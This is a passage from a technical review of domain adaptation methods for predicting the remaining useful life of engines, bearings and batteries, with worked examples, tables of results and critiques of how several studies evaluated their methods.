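Another approach changes the features themselves. With one feature, engineers can shift and rescale the source values so that they have the target's mean m_T and standard deviation s_T:

x* = m_T + (s_T/s_S)(x − m_S).

They then fit the model to the transformed source units and apply it to the target. With several features, covariance matrices replace the standard deviations:

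x* = m_T + C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2) (x − m_S).

CORAL, one of the methods in the DomainBed comparison, also matches the correlations between features. Matching works well if, for example, the new units' sensors all read five degrees too high.

Neural networks can match distributions in their internal features. The simplest method, adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN), replaces the means and variances stored in a network's normalisation layers with those of the target data. Other methods add a penalty during training. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function k(a, b) that is near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for dissimilar ones. The squared MMD is

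(average k within the source) + (average k within the target) − 2 × (average k between the two).

It is zero if the distributions are identical. Training then minimises the prediction error on source units plus a multiple of this penalty.

Adversarial training replaces the fixed measure with a second network that tries to tell the populations apart. In the version that Nejjar and colleagues describe, each training step works as follows:

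1. Take a batch of labelled source readings and a batch of unlabelled target readings.
2. Pass both through a shared feature extractor.
3. Use the source features to predict remaining life and calculate the error.
4. Have a domain classifier guess which population each set of features came from.
5. Adjust the domain classifier to guess better.
6. Adjust the feature extractor in two ways: to lower the error in remaining life, and to make the domain classifier guess worse.

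Step 6 uses a gradient reversal layer, which passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the domain classifier's training signal on the way back. The strength of the flipped signal rises gradually from 0 to 1 so that the extractor first learns features useful for prediction.

If a classifier trained to tell the populations apart using the finished features has an error rate of ε, then 2(1 − 2ε) measures how much the populations still differ in those features. It ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess, to 2, when it is always right. This estimates only the divergence term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, so a low value does not show that predictions for the target are accurate.

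### Matching healthy units with failing ones

Target units that are still running supply mostly early-life data, while the source runs continue to failure. Matching the two datasets' distributions can make a working model useless.

Suppose wear rises steadily from 0 in a new unit to 1 at failure, in both populations, and a sensor measures it exactly. The fraction of life left is then 1 minus the reading, and a model trained on the source needs no adaptation. The source readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the target units have used only 30% of their lives so far, their readings lie between 0 and 0.3. Matching means and standard deviations treats a target reading of 0.3 like a source reading of 1:

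| Life used by the target unit | True fraction left | Prediction after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 85% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% |

The average error rises from zero to 35 percentage points. A network with a shared feature extractor could learn the same distortion if another input, such as altitude, indicated which population a reading came from. Without such an input, it could make the populations look alike only by discarding information about wear. Zhao and colleagues proved that this conflict exists for populations with different mixes of outcomes.

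Many battery models use the same early cycles from every unit, which avoids mixing data from different ages. But if the target cells age more slowly, matching their data to the training data still removes a real difference.

*Domain-Adaptive Health Indicator Learning with Degradation-Stage Synchronized Sampling and Cross-Domain Autoencoder* (Choo, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mismatch also occurs within training batches. A random batch may contain healthy source readings and failing target readings, and the penalty then pushes the network to treat them as equivalent. Some of these mismatches should cancel over many batches if both populations have complete runs, but they cannot cancel if the target data contain no failing units.

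### Turbofan engines on longer flights

Operating phases can be mismatched too. A long flight spends a larger share of its time at cruising altitude than a short one, so matching all readings at once may pair one flight's climb with another's cruise. Nejjar and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each phase its own domain classifier. They defined the phases as climbing, steady or descending based on the rate of change in altitude, with a threshold of half a foot per second.

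They used 15 simulated engines from N-CMAPSS, five each for short, medium and long flights. All had the same type of fault, and the data ran from the start of the fault to failure. The table gives the RMSE, apparently in flights:

| Method | Short to long | Short to medium | Medium to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.34 | 4.59 | 2.63 |
| AdaBN | 7.13 | 5.03 | 3.23 |
| MMD penalty | 4.76 | 4.40 | 2.64 |
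| Adversarial, all phases together | 4.38 | 4.07 | 2.75 |
| Adversarial, phase by phase | 3.90 | 3.71 | 2.66 |
| Trained on labelled target engines | 2.17 | 3.16 | 2.17 |

When a model was adapted from short to long flights, phase-by-phase alignment closed about two-thirds of the gap between no adaptation and training on target labels. No method clearly improved predictions when adapting from medium to long flights, where the populations already differed little. AdaBN made predictions worse in two of the three tasks.

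Target labels may have influenced the short-to-long result. Nejjar and colleagues tuned each method on that task without separating training engines from test engines, and they do not state which error they used to choose the settings. If they used the error on long flights, the method relied on labels that it is supposed to do without. They reused the settings for the other two tasks. The short-to-medium task is the cleanest test because the tuning did not use its target engines, and its RMSE fell by 19%, from 4.59 to 3.71.

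Without separate test engines, the errors in the last row may also be in-sample errors, so the true gap between adaptation and training on target labels could be smaller than it looks.

It is also unclear whether separating the phases caused the improvement. Another variant had one classifier identify both the population and the phase, which encouraged features that revealed neither. Its errors were similar, at 3.97, 3.93 and 2.58. In the short-to-medium task, the phase-by-phase method had the lowest error even though its features made the populations easier to tell apart than ordinary adversarial training did.

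As in the compressor study, the network predicts a fraction, in this case of the period between fault and failure. An operator could not convert this fraction to flights in the same way while the engine was still running.

### Aligning stages of wear

Xu, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Across Conditions*, addressed the mismatch in life stages more directly, using bearings under different loads and speeds. Their method has four steps:

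1. Train a network, without labels, to compute features from the vibration signals.
2. Calculate how far each reading's features are from those of the first reading in the same run. Rescale these distances from 0 to 1 to get a health indicator.
3. Use clustering to divide each run into a healthy stage and a degraded one.
4. Train a predictor on a labelled source bearing. Add an MMD penalty that compares healthy readings with healthy ones and degraded readings with degraded ones, with more weight on readings that have a high health indicator.

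They tested six transfers between operating conditions in the PRONOSTIA bearing dataset. Each used one labelled source bearing, one unlabelled target bearing and another target bearing for testing. Remaining life apparently ran from 1 to 0 over each run. The average errors were:

| Version | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.250 |
| All readings aligned together | 0.147 |
| Aligned by stage, with a simpler feature network | 0.124 |
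| Full method | 0.079 |

Always predicting 0.5 would also give an error of 0.25, so the unadapted model was no better than a constant guess. The full method's error of 0.079 would be about 47 minutes for a bearing that lasts ten hours. The method's average error on a second dataset, XJTU-SY, was 0.119.

The six transfers share only three test bearings. Xu and colleagues also compared five penalty strengths by prediction error and used the best one. They described no separate validation bearings, so target labels probably influenced this choice.

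A more serious limitation is that the method needs the unlabelled target run to be complete. Rescaling gives the last reading a health indicator of 1, whether the bearing is about to fail or has just been installed. The penalty in step 4 also compares predicted remaining lives, not features. In a complete run, these predictions should spread from 1 to 0, as in the source, so the penalty pushes them towards the right range. For a bearing still in the first third of its life, the penalty would push some predictions towards zero far too early.

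Choo and colleagues synchronised the training batches instead. They divided the target run into stages wherever the signal strength changed markedly, divided the source run into the same number of stages, and filled each batch with source and target readings from the same stage. They tested this on compressors from a South Korean military cooling system and on the XJTU-SY bearings, and always used complete target runs to adapt the model.

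The score for the resulting health indicator combines monotonicity (40%), correlation with time (30%) and smoothness (30%). It doesn't measure errors in predicted life. Synchronised batches raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.74 for the compressors and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the bearings. Elapsed time alone would score about 1, so these gains don't show that the indicator would predict failures better.

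The method could also cause the mismatch it is meant to prevent if the target units were still running, because the target data determine the number of stages. If a young target unit had shown two stages, both healthy, the method would also divide each complete source run into two. It would then match the target's second healthy stage with the part of the source run that ends in failure.

### What running units can contribute

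New units normally start out healthy in both populations, so engineers can safely compare their first readings. If a target sensor in the wear example read 0.2 too high, its earliest readings would average about 0.2 instead of 0, and subtracting the difference would correct all later readings. Löwen and colleagues similarly divided each gearbox feature by its typical value early in the run.

Early readings can't show whether the new units will fail at a different level of wear, so estimating lifespan from the early trend, as in the compressor study, still requires assuming a failure threshold.

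### A few complete runs

Once some target units have failed, engineers can correct the model directly. In the earlier example with two lines, the true slope changed from −1 to −0.5, and the old line had an expected squared error of 1.35 in the new population. Suppose n units from that population have failed. Engineers could subtract the old line's average error on those units, or fit a new line to them alone. If the feature is normally distributed, the expected squared errors on further units are

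0.35(1 + 1/n) for the corrected line and 0.1(1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − 3) for the new one.

| Complete target runs | Old line, average corrected | New line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | – |
| 1 | 0.70 | – |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

A single complete run nearly halves the error. But the old slope is so wrong here that predicting the failed unit's lifetime for every other unit would do equally well. With four runs, fitting a new line is clearly better. If only the intercept had changed, the corrected line would have an error of 0.125 after four runs, and the new line's error would still be 0.25.

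Fine-tuning applies the same idea to a neural network by continuing its training on target runs. Nejjar and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a recurrent network improved predictions of remaining life, except when the source data covered several operating conditions and the target data only one.

### Pretraining on many battery datasets

Fine-tuning should work better if the original network has already learned from many populations. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* describes an attempt to build such a network for predicting battery lifetimes, using 16 public datasets with 977 batteries. The batteries cover 532 ageing conditions, each a unique combination of ten factors, including electrode materials, manufacturer, charging protocol and temperature. Of these conditions, 418 have only one battery each.

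The developers trained the general model on 13 lithium-ion datasets. Its inputs are voltage, current and capacity data from up to 100 early cycles, and a written description of the ten factors, which a language model converts into numbers. Parts of the network, called experts, specialise in particular electrode materials, cell shapes or temperatures, and the model uses only the experts that match each battery. The developers then made a specialised version for each target dataset by training the model further on that dataset's cells.

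Each of the 13 datasets was split at random, with 60% of the cells for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The test cells covered 60 conditions that also occurred in the training or validation cells and 55 that did not. The table's values for seen and unseen conditions are approximations calculated from the reported relative gains and the number of conditions in each group.

| Model | MAPE, all conditions | Seen conditions | Unseen conditions |
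|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, trained only on the target dataset | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| General PBT | 15.1% | 13% | 18% |
| Specialised PBT | 13.7% | 11% | 17% |

Specialising the general model lowered its error by 12.8% in relative terms under seen conditions and 6.6% under unseen ones. For a battery that lasts 1,000 cycles, a 17% error is 170 cycles. That may be accurate enough to drop clearly poor designs from a test programme, but not to rank similar ones.

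Here, a condition counts as unseen if its charging protocol is new, even if the training set contains other cells of the same type from the same laboratory. Every dataset in this test contributed cells to the training set.

The specialised versions also need a lot of data from the target. With a 60/20/20 split, four of every five cells must reach the end of life before the model predicts the lifetime of the fifth. Further training did not always help other networks either, improving an ordinary transformer on 10 of 12 datasets and a simpler network on 8.

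Part of the general model's accuracy probably comes from the description of each battery. Given only the first cycle, the model had a lower error than the next-best pretrained network given 100 cycles. A single cycle cannot show how a battery has changed, so the model must rely largely on the battery's design, protocol and initial state. As in the study by Geslin and colleagues, design and protocol cannot distinguish between identically used cells. Many of the test conditions have only one cell, so the test provides little evidence of whether the model can distinguish between such cells.

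Three other datasets, covering large industrial lithium-ion cells, sodium-ion cells and zinc-ion cells, lay outside the range of the pretraining data. The general model had high errors when applied to them directly. After the developers specialised it on labelled cells from each dataset, its MAPE was 42%, 19% and 31% lower, respectively, than that of the best alternative. These relative gains don't show whether the predictions were good enough to use. If the best alternative had a MAPE of 60%, for example, a 31% reduction would still leave an error of about 41%.

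### Holding out whole datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their network, NOCE-Net, a harder test by excluding five whole datasets from its training. NOCE-Net predicts voltage from a battery's planned current, temperature and past use. Its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 10.4% on new batteries from the training datasets and 13.7% on the held-out datasets, where the best competing network had a MAPE of 24.4%.

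Some of the held-out datasets resembled the training data. One contains lithium iron phosphate cells with the same nominal capacity as the Severson cells in the training data. Another comes from the same collection as a training dataset and has the same cell chemistry and capacity. NOCE-Net had its lowest error, 7.8%, on that second dataset. Its highest error, 18.0%, was on electric-vehicle cells whose anodes contain silicon, which is not listed for any of the training datasets.

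Bhattacharjee and colleagues then fine-tuned the last layers on roughly the first 50 full cycles of each test battery. This reduced the average MAPE on the held-out datasets to 8.2%, without any battery having to fail first.

They also tested whether the network's internal state contained information about ageing. The main component of this state rose with the cycle count, with a rank correlation of 1.000, so it could have tracked only the number of cycles. But on the held-out datasets overall, capacity predictions based on the internal state had a 53% lower MAPE than a straight line fitted to the cycle count. The cycle count still predicted better on three datasets, one of them held out.

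The predicted capacity curves generally had the right shape (their average correlation with the true curves was 0.86), but often the wrong level and slope. The average offsets for individual datasets ranged from about 16 percentage points of nominal capacity in one direction to 13 in the other.

To correct these errors, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small additional network for each dataset, using capacity measurements from 30% of its batteries:

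| Dataset | In NOCE-Net's training data | MAPE | Mean absolute error, points of nominal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford electric-vehicle cells | No | 5.5% | 0.9 |
| XJTU, full cycles | No | 32.1% | 1.4 |
| HUST | No | 30.9% | 1.5 |
| Severson cells (MATR) | Yes | 21.6% | 1.5 |
| TJU | Yes | 51.3% | 2.6 |
| XJTU, partial cycles | Yes | 39.0% | 3.2 |
| Pouch cells of Li and colleagues | Yes | 71.4% | 7.1 |
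| NASA, random discharges | Yes | 76.6% | 12.7 |

The percentage errors look worse than the errors in capacity because the study sets health to zero at 80% of nominal capacity, so a small error near the end of life becomes a large percentage. An error of 1.5 percentage points in capacity is still substantial, since a cell's useful life covers only 20 points. The two datasets with the largest errors were both in the original training data. They contain cells with varied partial cycles, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to slow fading and large differences between cells within each dataset.
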